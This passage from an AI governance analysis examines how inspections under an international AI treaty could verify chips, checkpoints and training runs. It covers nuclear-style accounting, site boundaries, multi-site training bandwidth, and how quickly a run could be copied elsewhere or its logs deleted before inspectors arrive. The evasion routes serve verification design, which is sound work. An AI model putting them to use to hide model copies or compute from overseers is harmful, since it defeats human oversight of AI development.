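The same bookkeeping can miss a transfer of checkpoints. For example, the home campus starts with 40, the training run saves 10 more, and the operator deletes 5. The records list 45 and inspectors find 45, even if the operator has secretly sent a copy of the latest checkpoint to site D, because the original stays at the home campus. A secret shipment of plutonium leaves a shortage at the sender's end, but a secret transfer of data leaves only an extra copy at the receiver's end, which inspectors will find only if they already have a reason to look there.

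Deleting a model is just as hard to account for. Safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed or diluted beyond use, or has become practicably irrecoverable. If a treaty required the company to destroy a model, inspectors could watch the company erase all 45 checkpoints and still have no grounds for concluding that no copy remained.

The reporting schedule is also designed for slow-moving goods. Its deadlines would be tolerable for pallets of chips but useless for a digital file. A state has until 30 days after the end of the month in which its stock changes to report the change, so a transfer on the first of the month can go unreported for about two months. For exports above the threshold, the state must normally give notice at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping.

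Computing time is more promising to balance than model data because nobody can copy it or save it for later. Over 100 days, A, B and C supply 35 million chip-days. If the operator attributes 18 million to training, 12 million to inference and 3 million to idling and repairs, the remaining 2 million need an explanation. Inspectors can count the chips themselves, but to check the operator's figures for how the chips were used, they would need meters or logs they could trust.

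Belfield bases the nuclear analogy on the usual case for inspecting chips and adds a comparison of the two supply chains. He writes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He also concedes that advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling. That seems right for visibility, since a training run spread over many modest buildings is harder to spot than one on an enormous campus. But distributed training weakens chip accounting less. Chips scattered over 40 sites take longer to count than chips at one site, but each chip is still at a single site, and the registry can begin at the factory.

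### When the state draws the map

An AI treaty that copied the nuclear definition of a site would let the inspected state draw the boundary, which is the definition's most obvious weakness. A government could declare a chip hall but leave out its storage building. That would break the rule on essential services, but inspectors would discover it only after the state had drawn the boundary.

The IAEA's guidelines give an example of a site boundary that shrank. Three buildings at a research center in the fictional country of Ruritania were once used to study low-grade uranium ore. Private companies bought them, two for bioengineering and one for solid-state physics, and the state excluded them from its new site boundary. A note to the IAEA explains the change and adds that the owners are willing to meet the agency, although they consider their work highly proprietary.

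Leaving out those buildings is defensible because they no longer serve the nuclear site. The sale alone would not justify leaving them out, since ownership isn't supposed to matter. If the hypothetical company sold its storage hall to a subsidiary and rented it back, the hall would still serve A and B and should stay on the map.

The IAEA can look for suspicious boundaries by comparing a state's map of a site with satellite images and earlier declarations. The guidelines call for the map to show the exact boundary and every building, with coordinates if possible. They also recommend that the state explain any boundary that looks odd, such as one that seems drawn to exclude a building. For a data center, comparing the map with satellite images would reveal that a building was missing from the declaration, but not whether the building held model checkpoints or only offices.

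If the IAEA is not satisfied, it normally gives the state a chance to clear up the question before requesting access, unless it considers that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, it may not draw conclusions until the state has had that chance. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need to use the exception freely, because asking about a model checkpoint before requesting access gives the operator time to move it.

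If the answers remain inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which can include places outside the routine ones. The two sides must consult at once, but the extra access still requires the state's agreement. If they disagree about whether the access is necessary, the state can take the question to the Board of Governors, and either side can go to binding arbitration. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two elect a third. If one side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, so a government could delay the tribunal's formation by a month by not naming its arbitrator.

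If the Board decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, whether or not a dispute is under way. It can also find, without proving a violation, that the IAEA is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place. The state can't take that finding to arbitration.

That last power would be especially valuable for AI, where inspectors may never be able to prove that a copy of a model left the site. A government that kept a storage building off its site map could still be found in default because the omission prevented inspectors from settling the question. However, the power would have to be used with restraint, because data can always have been copied and an AI inspectorate could truthfully report after any inspection that it was unable to rule this out. The treaty would therefore have to specify which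 uncertainties count against the state.

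## How one training run is spread over several sites

Existing treaties would treat campus C and the home campus as separate places. Whether the two can still train one model together at a reasonable speed depends on how much data they must exchange and how long the chips can wait for it. Some exchanges in a training run work only over short links, while others work well across 1,000 kilometres of fiber.

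### What the chips send each other

A training run repeats the same kind of step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, measure its errors and compute a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust that parameter to reduce the errors. Engineers call training several copies of the model side by side data parallelism, and a step goes like this:

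1. All the copies start with identical parameters.
2. Each copy processes its own share of the batch and computes its own gradient.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy adjusts its parameters by the same average, so the copies are identical again.

The copies of the model have to synchronize only once per training step. Each synchronization transfers a lot of data, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. But the chips finish the last layer's gradient first and can send it while they work on the earlier layers.

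Communication inside a copy is much more demanding. A leading model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each copy occupies many chips, often thousands. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, list the usual ways of dividing it. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer among several chips. Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different chips, which pass their intermediate results, called activations, to the chips holding the next group. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many specialized parts and use only a few of them for any given word. Expert parallelism puts those parts on different chips. However the operator divides the model, the chips in a copy must exchange results many times in every step.

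Distance lengthens each of those waits. Suppose the chips in a copy have to wait for one another four times in each of 100 layers, and the operator feeds the batch through in 50 small portions. That makes 20,000 waits per step. Inside a building, where a message might take 5 microseconds, they add up to a tenth of a second. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of fiber, so a message from B to C takes 5.5 milliseconds, and the waits would add 110 seconds to a step that should take about 10 seconds. If two copies exchange gradients once per step, the round trip between B and C adds only 11 milliseconds.

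Traffic inside a site also far exceeds what long links can carry. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the network in a Fairwater data center connects chips to one another at 800 Gbit/s. If 100,000 chips all sent data at that speed, they would produce 80,000 Tbit/s, which is 80,000 times the capacity of the link between B and C. Operators therefore try to keep each copy of the model at one site and send only the traffic between copies over long links.

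### How much bandwidth the copies need

A simple estimate shows which links can support which kind of training:

bandwidth needed = bytes exchanged per synchronization ÷ (steps between synchronizations × seconds per step)

Synchronizing a model with one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, moves 2 trillion bytes, or 16 terabits. The table compares this with the links in the company example, assuming steps of 10 seconds.

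| Synchronization | Bandwidth needed | A–B (10 Tbit/s) | B–C (1 Tbit/s) | C–D (5 Gbit/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | 1.6 Tbit/s | Enough | Too slow | Too slow |
| Every 100 steps | 16 Gbit/s | Enough | Enough | Too slow |
| Every 400 steps | 4 Gbit/s | Enough | Enough | Just enough |

Buildings A and B can train together as if they were one building. Campus C cannot quite do the same, because its link takes 16 seconds to carry a synchronization that should fit into 10. Synchronizing every other step or sending 1 byte per parameter instead of 2 would solve that. Site D's link takes 3,200 seconds, or 53 minutes, to carry one synchronization, so D has to train on its own for at least 320 steps at a time.

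*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) similarly calculates that exchanging a trillion one-byte parameters every second requires about 10 Tbit/s. The formula gives 8 Tbit/s, which is close enough for a rough estimate.

The formula assumes that data can flow continuously while the chips compute. If the chips have to wait for some of the data, the link must be faster. For a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps, the formula gives 80 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of such a model split between two data centers. Keeping the chips busy half the time took 49 Gbit/s, and keeping them busy 99% of the time took 195 Gbit/s.

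The amount of data each site sends also depends on the number of sites. In the common ring method, each site passes partial sums to its neighbor, and with n sites each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the model. That is the model's size for two sites, 1.5 times for four and 1.75 times for eight. The estimate leaves out lost packets and other traffic on the link, such as training data and checkpoints. Most importantly, it doesn't show whether copies that go 400 steps without synchronizing will produce a good model.

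### Training that synchronizes rarely

In ordinary data parallelism, chips synchronize their copies of the model at every step. Low-communication training lets separate groups of chips train their own copies for many steps before reconciling them. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

Each group trains its own copy of the model normally for a fixed number of steps, then subtracts its current parameters from the ones it had at the last synchronization. The groups average these differences. A second optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes) treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the old parameters, and every group continues from the result. The second optimizer has momentum, so it also takes the direction of earlier updates into account. According to Douillard and colleagues, this method gives a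 much better model than averaging the groups' parameters.

Synchronizing every 100 steps reduces the total traffic by a factor of 100, but the original DiLoCo still sends that traffic in a burst at each synchronization. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, cuts the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. This makes the traffic fairly steady and lets the chips keep computing while a fragment is being sent, but all the groups still have to wait for the slowest one.

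Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes that requirement. A central program, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, collects a fragment from whichever groups are ready and can wait briefly for slower ones. It then merges what it has, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends the merged fragment back. Groups can use different generations of chips and can leave or join mid-run.

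In the tests, Douillard and colleagues divided each model into 24 fragments and synchronized each fragment every 24 steps. For the trillion-parameter model, this schedule would need about 67 Gbit/s, or 17 Gbit/s if each number took 4 bits instead of 16. Campus C could easily keep up, but site D's link would need 80 steps for each full synchronization even with 4-bit numbers, more than three times the interval in the tests. Compressing the numbers to as few as 4 bits seems to do little harm to the model. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit compression increased the error measure by 0.09%, while 2-bit compression increased it by 32%.

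Decoupled DiLoCo produces models that score about as well as those trained with ordinary data parallelism, but the models tested were small. At 9 billion parameters, it averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for ordinary data parallelism, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. Its models with 2 and 5 billion parameters were also slightly behind on images. More training data seems to help, since a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) beat its data-parallel counterpart on both kinds of benchmark. Splitting training across more groups may lower image scores. Going from 8 groups to 16 reduced the image average of a small, briefly trained model from 37.6 to 33.6, though its text score hardly changed.

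The largest model in the comparisons had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size in the estimate above. The paper's figures for clusters of more than a million chips come from simulated failures across 1.2 million chips. In the simulation, eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips after a fault. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. The method seems likely to work on larger models, because the gap to ordinary training did not grow with model size, but an inspectorate should not treat that as established.

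### Runs at full scale

Meta has published the most detail about training a leading model in several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips across several.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which each building contains several zones, and switches at the top of each building connect directly to those in every other building. If all the chips sent data out of their zone at once, each would get a bit more than a third of its normal speed (a ratio of 1 to 2.8), and the same ratio applies between buildings. The delay between two chips is 7 times as long across racks in the same zone as it is within a rack, 15 times as long across zones and 30 times as long across buildings.

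Salpekar and colleagues put each copy of the model within one zone or one building and let the copies exchange gradients between buildings. A normal training step takes about 20 seconds. At this scale, something breaks roughly every 18 minutes. Restarting all the chips together takes about 10 minutes each time, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Letting the other copies continue while one recovers raises this to 80%. The team measured the recovery on 98,000 chips but checked the effect on the model's quality with only 256.

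In the setup that Li and colleagues describe, data parallelism also crosses between buildings, but the copies of the model save memory by dividing the parameters among themselves and fetching the missing ones when needed. Parameters as well as gradients therefore cross between buildings in every step, and an inspector who had access to one building at the wrong moment might not find a complete model there. Only 11.3% of traffic went between buildings. 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building, and both delays are tiny next to a 20-second step.

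This layout doesn't suit every model. Li and colleagues ran tests on a small cluster with deliberately slowed links. Sending gradients over the slow link was 28% faster than sending activations for a 17-billion-parameter model without experts, but sending activations was 49% faster for a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts. This is because each extra expert adds parameters, which makes the gradient larger, while any given word still passes through only a few experts. A treaty that defined distributed training as an exchange of gradients could therefore miss a run whose sites exchange activations.

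Google and OpenAI have also confirmed that they train across sites, but in less detail, in statements collected by Lockwood. Google said that it trained the first Gemini models at several sites, with several clusters at each, in groups of 4,096 chips. OpenAI confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. *FoMoE* (2026), a paper about training mixtures of experts in separate data centers, notes that Google also trained Gemini 2.5 in connected data centers. Nobody outside Google knows the distances, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests, based on the likely amount of computation, that two to four nearby buildings would have been enough. Google has not confirmed this.

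Microsoft has built for longer distances. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, is roughly 1,000 kilometres from the one in Wisconsin, about as far as campus C is from the home campus. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network that connects the two and will later reach other sites, so that one job can run on all of them. The network uses 120,000 miles of fiber, some new and some that Microsoft bought years before. According to Lockwood, a Microsoft executive said the network's bandwidth is up to 400 terabits. Even a hundredth of that between two sites would be 4 Tbit/s, more than enough to synchronize the trillion-parameter model at every step.

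These announcements describe the network's purpose but do not name a model that Wisconsin and Atlanta trained together or give a training speed. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that companies would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The firm public evidence for training at the largest scale therefore comes from nearby buildings. For sites 1,000 kilometres apart, the evidence is a network designed for such training and Microsoft's good commercial reasons for paying for it.

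### Smaller runs over longer distances

Engineers have tried much longer distances with smaller models. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested ordinary data parallelism on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. This is the closest thing to a full-scale run at that distance, but it shows only that the technique works, not that anyone has finished training a model with it.

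Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four parts of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in a single data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since it used only the minimum bandwidth available and a company planning a big run would reserve more. Still, the result matters for inspections because the run needed only spare capacity on an existing network, so no one had to build a special link.

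The most extreme cases are runs over the ordinary internet. In July 2026, Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research reported that volunteers and the company had trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The volunteers contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run. The run was 63% as efficient as a normal cluster of H100 chips, and the model was nearly as good as one trained in the usual way.

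Agora is also an exception to the rule that one copy of a model needs short links. It cuts the model into seven stages, and each participating machine holds only one, so the activations travel over home internet connections. This works because the software compresses them about a hundredfold. After testing various speeds, the team set a minimum of 200 Mbit/s and a maximum round trip of 80 milliseconds for each participant. An inspector who seized one machine would find about a seventh of the model at most.

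Agora was a small run, however. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 2.6 × 10²² operations. That is roughly one twenty-thousandth of the approximately 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of when it published its study. Matching Grok 4 in the same 40 days would take millions of such machines. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes an even smaller academic run, in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained jointly on the LUMI, Frontier and Snellius supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands, so a training run can already involve three governments.

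Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, is easier to split. One group of chips generates the attempts and another updates the model, so the two groups do not need to synchronize gradients with each other. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with the two groups in different data centers. At first, every chip generating attempts waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters in each 68-second step. The developers then had one pair of chips fetch the parameters over the long link and pass them on locally. That pair waited 2.5 seconds, the others waited less than half a second, and the step took 60 seconds. Because the chips generating attempts run the model without training it, an inspector who saw only their building could easily mistake it for an ordinary inference site.

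### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

Nobody has yet published an account of a leading model trained at dozens of distant sites, but Epoch AI has worked out what it would take. Because 10 gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place, its design uses 23 sites next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fiber connects them.

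The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens are not worthwhile. At that batch size, training takes 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The sites synchronize at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism, so the design does not rely on DiLoCo or reduce the model's quality.

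The study allows the synchronizations to lengthen the run by no more than 5%, even if the chips sit idle during each one. That leaves about a quarter of a second to send 72 trillion 2-byte numbers around the ring. Light needs only 24 milliseconds of that to cover the distance, and the rest is available for transmitting the data. Each link therefore has to carry 6,000 Tbit/s in both directions, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Spread over the whole step, the same data would need only about 240 Tbit/s, so an operator who sent data while the chips were computing could manage with much less bandwidth.

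Even a 6,000 Tbit/s network would add only about 0.2% to the total cost. Epoch AI estimates about $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The data center buildings would cost around $90 billion and the computing racks another $150 billion.

All of this is calculated, and some of the assumptions are generous. The study assumes that the power plants' spare capacity is available, though the plants have not offered it, and that each site already works well internally. But even if the network cost ten times as much, it would still be less than 2% of the total cost, so I doubt that the price of fiber will keep training runs on one campus.

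### Why operators still build large campuses

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get it. Splitting a run across sites adds network links that can fail and complicates scheduling, checkpoints and synchronization. Each site needs its own permits, workers and materials, and fiber that crosses state lines needs further permits. A campus can also use any training method that works across distant sites, and it could use future methods that need more communication than distant sites can support.

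Li and colleagues observed packet losses between Meta's regions that were more than 20 times as high as those inside a building. They also used spools of fiber to simulate distances of up to 500 kilometres. Most transfer times grew in proportion to distance, but engineers had to tune the software by hand beyond 100 kilometres when 16 chips combined 2 gigabytes of data.

Even exchanges between copies can become sensitive to delay if the software handles them badly. In one of Meta's simulations, 1,024 chips passed pieces of the gradient around a ring. The pieces were so small that delay took up most of the time, and a link delay of one millisecond slowed training sharply. If the chips in each building combine their gradients first and send only the result to the other buildings, fewer long-distance transfers are needed. This uses more memory, though, and was slightly slower in a small-cluster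 test when the links were reasonably fast.

Shortages of power and land are a reason to spread training over several sites. Epoch AI notes that in the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, and that utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. Microsoft says it put the second Fairwater site so far from the first because of land and power. Even so, the developer Crusoe has designed a single campus in Wyoming to grow from 1.8 gigawatts to 10.

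For runs above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to use several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. These would be easy to see from space, and an inspectorate could keep a list of them. Inspectors would need different methods for a run spread over more than 1,000 small sites, though Epoch AI sees little benefit in using so many sites "except perhaps for concealing them". Commercial operators have no reason to pay for concealment, so their choices are a poor guide to how a government would hide a run from inspectors.

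## How fast a training run can leave a site

Suppose the invented company is training a model with one trillion parameters on all 200,000 chips at its home campus. The run is halfway through its 100 days when the government learns that inspectors are coming. Under the chemical weapons rules, the inspectors may land as little as 12 hours later, but the government can keep them off the campus until 120 hours after the notice. To continue the run elsewhere, the company has to save a checkpoint, copy it, make the training data available at the new site, find free chips there and restart the software.

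Operators routinely do each of these things because chips break and the availability of cheap capacity changes, and several have published timings. Nobody seems to have published a timing for moving a 200,000-chip run from one campus to another, so this estimate combines figures from different systems.

### Saving and copying the checkpoint

A checkpoint is several times larger than the model it saves. For each parameter, it typically holds the value the chips compute with (2 bytes), a more precise master copy (4 bytes) and two running averages the optimizer uses (8 bytes in total). That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes (TB) for a trillion parameters. Measured sizes are close to this. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives 13.8 TB for a trillion-parameter model. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), an analysis of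 a 102-billion-parameter run on 480 chips, gives about 1.3 TB, or just under 13 bytes per parameter.

Saving a 13.8 TB checkpoint takes 51 seconds at the 273 gigabytes per second that the 2021 system reached, and Lablup estimates 18 to 32 seconds for its smaller checkpoints. The operator would usually already have a recent checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues save one every 100 steps, which is about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step.

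The copying time is the size of the data in bits divided by the speed of the link. The table gives the copying times for four amounts of data over the company's links.

| Data | Size | 10 Tbit/s (A–B) | 1 Tbit/s (B–C) | 5 Gbit/s (C–D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of the trillion-parameter model | 2 TB | 2 seconds | 16 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Its full checkpoint | 14 TB | 11 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 hours |
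| 30 trillion tokens of text | 120 TB | 96 seconds | 16 minutes | 53 hours |
| Checkpoint of a 72-trillion-parameter model | 1,008 TB | 13 minutes | 2 hours | 19 days |

The operator can run the model with the weights alone, but needs the full checkpoint to resume training exactly where it stopped. Even over the slowest link, the checkpoint arrives in half of the 12 hours' notice. That link's speed is within the usual range for links between clouds. *AuroraRL* (2026), a paper about training with chips from several clouds, gives this range as 1 to 10 Gbit/s. The slowest link would delay the operator for longer than the inspectors' 120 hours only if the model were as large as the one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design.

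Copying 14 TB out of a site within 120 hours' notice takes a link of at least 0.26 Gbit/s, which some households have. With 12 hours' notice, it takes 2.6 Gbit/s. Nuclear inspectors can give two hours' notice for other buildings on a site they are already visiting. That notice period would raise the required speed to 16 Gbit/s, still far below the speed of the link to campus C. Inspectors would have to enter within two minutes of giving notice to arrive before a copy over that link finished.

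The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspected state to start logging vehicles 24 hours after the minimum notice. By then, the link to site D could have carried the checkpoint almost four times.

Cost would not stop an operator from moving a training run. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that moves training jobs and their checkpoints between cloud regions in search of cheap chips. It reports that cloud providers charge $0.02 to $0.14 for each gigabyte that leaves a region, so sending 14 TB costs between $280 and about $2,000. The software makes such moves automatically and for ordinary commercial reasons. An inspectorate that learned of a transfer shortly after giving notice would therefore have reason to ask questions, but not proof of evasion.

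### Making the training data available

The training data can be much larger than the checkpoint. Meta (2025) says it trained Llama 4 on 30 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, the text takes up 120 TB, more than eight times the size of the checkpoint, and images or video would add to that.

However, the new site doesn't need all the text on the first day. A run that reads 30 trillion tokens in 100 days reads about 3.5 million tokens, or 14 megabytes, per second. A link of little more than 0.1 Gbit/s can deliver that while the chips train, so even site D could start long before the whole dataset arrived.

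Meta's engineers found that data was a much bigger problem for the company's training jobs as a whole. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that assigns those jobs to data centers in tens of regions. The jobs draw on a store of several exabytes, including records of what users do, and performance is unacceptable when the chips and data are in different regions. Copying one exabyte at 1 Tbit/s takes three months. Meta's software therefore works out every day which data to keep in which regions, so that the data for later jobs will be in the same region as suitable chips.

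Inspectors who give a few days' notice could catch an operator whose run depends on a huge data store in one place, but not one that has already replicated the data, as Meta does to keep its chips busy.

### Restarting on a different set of chips

The new site will rarely have the same number of chips as the old one, so the software has to divide the model differently, which current software can do. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), every piece of a saved checkpoint includes its position in the full set of weights, so the operator can load the checkpoint under a different division of the model.

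Most of the time needed to restart a training run is spent on preparation. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), the machines take minutes to fetch the software and minutes more to install other programs that it needs. The chips then set up connections with one another before loading the checkpoint, which takes tens of seconds. Connecting the chips takes longer in larger clusters. *FFTrainer* cites 1,000 seconds for 2,048 chips, but Salpekar and colleagues needed only about 200 seconds for 98,000 chips using Meta's own version of the communication software.

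Recovery is fast when standby machines are ready and the checkpoint is held in memory. *Leto* (2026) reports a recovery time of 88 seconds under those conditions, 53 of which were spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint. An operator who saved just before a planned move would avoid that repeated work.

| What restarted | Time |
| --- | --- |
| A job with standby machines ready (*Leto*) | 88 seconds |
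| A 14-billion-parameter model on 8 cloud chips (Li, Xia and colleagues) | 5 to 10 minutes |
| A run on 98,000 chips (Salpekar and colleagues) | Up to 10 minutes |
| A run on 480 chips, loading only (Lablup) | 33 minutes on average |
| The same run, total downtime with automatic retries (Lablup) | 1.9 hours (median) |
| The same run, total downtime with manual recovery (Lablup) | 3.3 hours (median) |

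The run with 480 chips took longer than the one with 98,000. Lablup found that its storage delivered data at only about a fifth of its maximum speed during loading, and doubts that a faster network would have helped much. Much of the delay came from queues of requests and from the software that reassembles the checkpoint.

These restarts were also on machines that the operators already knew. A first start at an unfamiliar site would probably go worse. In the run that Lablup analyzed, tests with two to four machines did not reveal a storage problem that appeared only when 60 machines worked together, and a data-loading fault once stretched the start-up to more than eight hours. Restarts can also fail, and only four of 12 series of automatic retries got the run going again.

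To move the training run from the home campus to campus C, the company would need about a minute to save, two minutes to copy, and anywhere from ten minutes to several hours to restart. Even with an eight-hour start-up, the model could be training at C before the inspectors' plane landed. This assumes that C has spare chips.

### Spare chips are the real limit

Storing a checkpoint at a new site takes only disk space, but a run on 200,000 chips needs 200,000 free chips there to continue at full speed. Campus C has 150,000. If the company cleared all of them, the run would continue at about three-quarters of its former speed, and the remaining 50 days of work would take 67 days. At site D alone, with 50,000 chips, the same work would take 200 days.

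C and D together have exactly the right number. But the link between them is so slow that the company would have to use low-communication training. It would also have to stop everything else at both sites, which its customers would notice if C was serving them.

Large operators rarely have idle chips. Choudhury and colleagues write that Meta's training clusters are always full, because low-priority experiments take up whatever the important jobs leave free. When an important job arrives, the system checkpoints a less important one and removes it. A full cluster can therefore make room quickly if its operator has enough work that can wait.

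How much work can wait varies by region. In Meta's most overloaded region, high-priority jobs needed 2.63 times as many chips as the region had. A new system cut that ratio to 0.98 by spreading work across regions, but high-priority jobs still needed nearly every chip there.

Renting replacements would be harder still. Li, Xia and colleagues tracked for a week whether 16 H100 chips were available at a discount in each of 13 Google Cloud locations. Availability changed from hour to hour, but the locations rarely ran out at the same time, so a small job could nearly always continue somewhere. But the home campus's run is 12,500 times as large. *Sailor* (2025) notes that big clusters of identical high-end chips are scarce in public clouds, though older chips are plentiful because servers stay in use for about six years.

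The chips also need the right network. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that one late transfer can delay a whole job, and describes a network built to connect about 131,000 chips through two layers of switches. Collecting the same number of chips from ordinary cloud buildings would not produce an equivalent cluster. Even low-communication training would need a fast network within each group of chips.

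A leading training run could move to only a few places without slowing down badly, and those places are hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are.

The shortage of chips helps inspectors more than a shorter notice period would. They can't arrive before a two-minute copy finishes, but with a good chip registry they could work out before giving notice which sites have enough chips to take over the run. The shortage mostly gives them time, though, because a run that loses a quarter of its speed still produces the same model 17 days later.

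### When nothing has to move

Sometimes the destination already has a current copy of the model. Salpekar and colleagues ran 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters on 98,000 chips in four buildings. Each copy had its own full set of weights and optimizer state, so no building depended on another for either.

The team then deliberately shut down one copy. Training stopped for about three minutes, then the other 11 copies resumed at the same speed per chip. The engineers traced half of the stop to a power-smoothing feature and a software bug, and expect fixes for both to shorten it to about a minute and a half. They did not test the loss of a whole building. If each building held three copies, losing one building would leave nine copies running and reduce the run to three-quarters of its speed.

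Some runs are built differently. Meta's other layout, which Li and colleagues describe, splits the parameters across buildings, so if one building were lost, the others would have to resume from a saved checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning also leaves incomplete copies of a training run at other sites. In the ByteDance system that *TensorHub* describes, the chips that generate attempts receive new weights every few minutes to tens of minutes, but not the optimizer state. Someone could run the model there at once, or start training it further, but could not resume the original run exactly. This can happen even over slow links. For an 8-billion-parameter model, *AuroraRL* cuts the data sent at each step by a factor of 79.

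Decoupled DiLoCo lets groups of chips leave in the middle of a training run. If the company were using it across A, B and C, it could disconnect the home campus as soon as the notice arrived, and C would continue the run with 43% of the chips.

In cases like these, even inspectors who arrived at the home campus without notice would be too late to find the whole run there. A shorter notice period helps mainly by giving the operator less time to remove evidence.

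### What the operator leaves behind

The chips are the heaviest evidence to move. Microsoft fits up to 72 of them in a rack at Fairwater, and each rack draws about 140 kilowatts. At that density, the home campus's 200,000 chips would fill about 2,800 racks and draw 390 megawatts. To remove them in 120 hours, the company would have to disconnect a rack from power and cooling and load it onto a truck every two and a half minutes, day and night. The substation and cooling plant would remain, and inspectors could use them to estimate how many chips the buildings had been able to support.

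Other evidence is easier to remove, and most of it proves less than inspectors would like.

| What remains | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | How much computing the site can do | Whether it did any |
| Power and cooling equipment | The largest cluster the site could have run | Whether the chips were ever there |
| Electricity records | Roughly how much computing took place, and when | Which model, and whether it was training |
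| Network records | When large amounts of data left, and by which link | What the data was |
| Checkpoints and job logs | Which run took place, for how long and on how many chips | Whether there are copies elsewhere |
| Staff | What the run was for and where it went | Whether they are telling the truth |

Electricity records are useful because the utility keeps its own set. Half of the 100-day run would use about 470 gigawatt-hours, far too much for a campus that was supposed to be idle. But the total would not show whether the chips were used for training or inference, since both can keep them busy.

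A more detailed record might separate them. In Lablup's data, the chips were more than 99% busy during stable training, with a short dip roughly every 2 hours and 13 minutes when the run saved a checkpoint. But operators have good reason to smooth out such patterns, because sudden swings in demand strain the grid. Microsoft does this by adding work during quiet moments, setting power thresholds on the chips and storing energy on site. Baker and colleagues consider power sensors a promising way to check an operator's account of its computing, but the sensors and the models for interpreting their readings still need development.

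Records of network traffic would help most on links that are usually quiet. Six hours of continuous traffic to site D would stand out if D rarely received anything. A checkpoint sent over the link to C might not stand out, because it is only as large as seven ordinary synchronizations of the same model.

Inspectors could learn the most from stored files and logs. During the 55 days that Lablup studied, stored data grew by about 510 TB, mainly because of old checkpoints. That is enough space for almost 400 of them. The analysts also used measurements taken every 30 seconds to identify 523 separate saves without opening any checkpoints. The time between saves changed when the run switched to longer texts, so the measurements also reflected different stages of training. An inspector with similar records could reconstruct much of a run's history without seeing the model.

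An operator can easily delete files in 12 hours. Some records also disappear in normal operation, such as the data that Salpekar and colleagues use to trace faults, which stays in the machines' memory only temporarily. Logs are much better evidence if someone other than the operator has had a copy all along. In the run that Lablup analyzed, five organizations shared one monitoring system, which would make it harder for any one of them to rewrite the record unnoticed.

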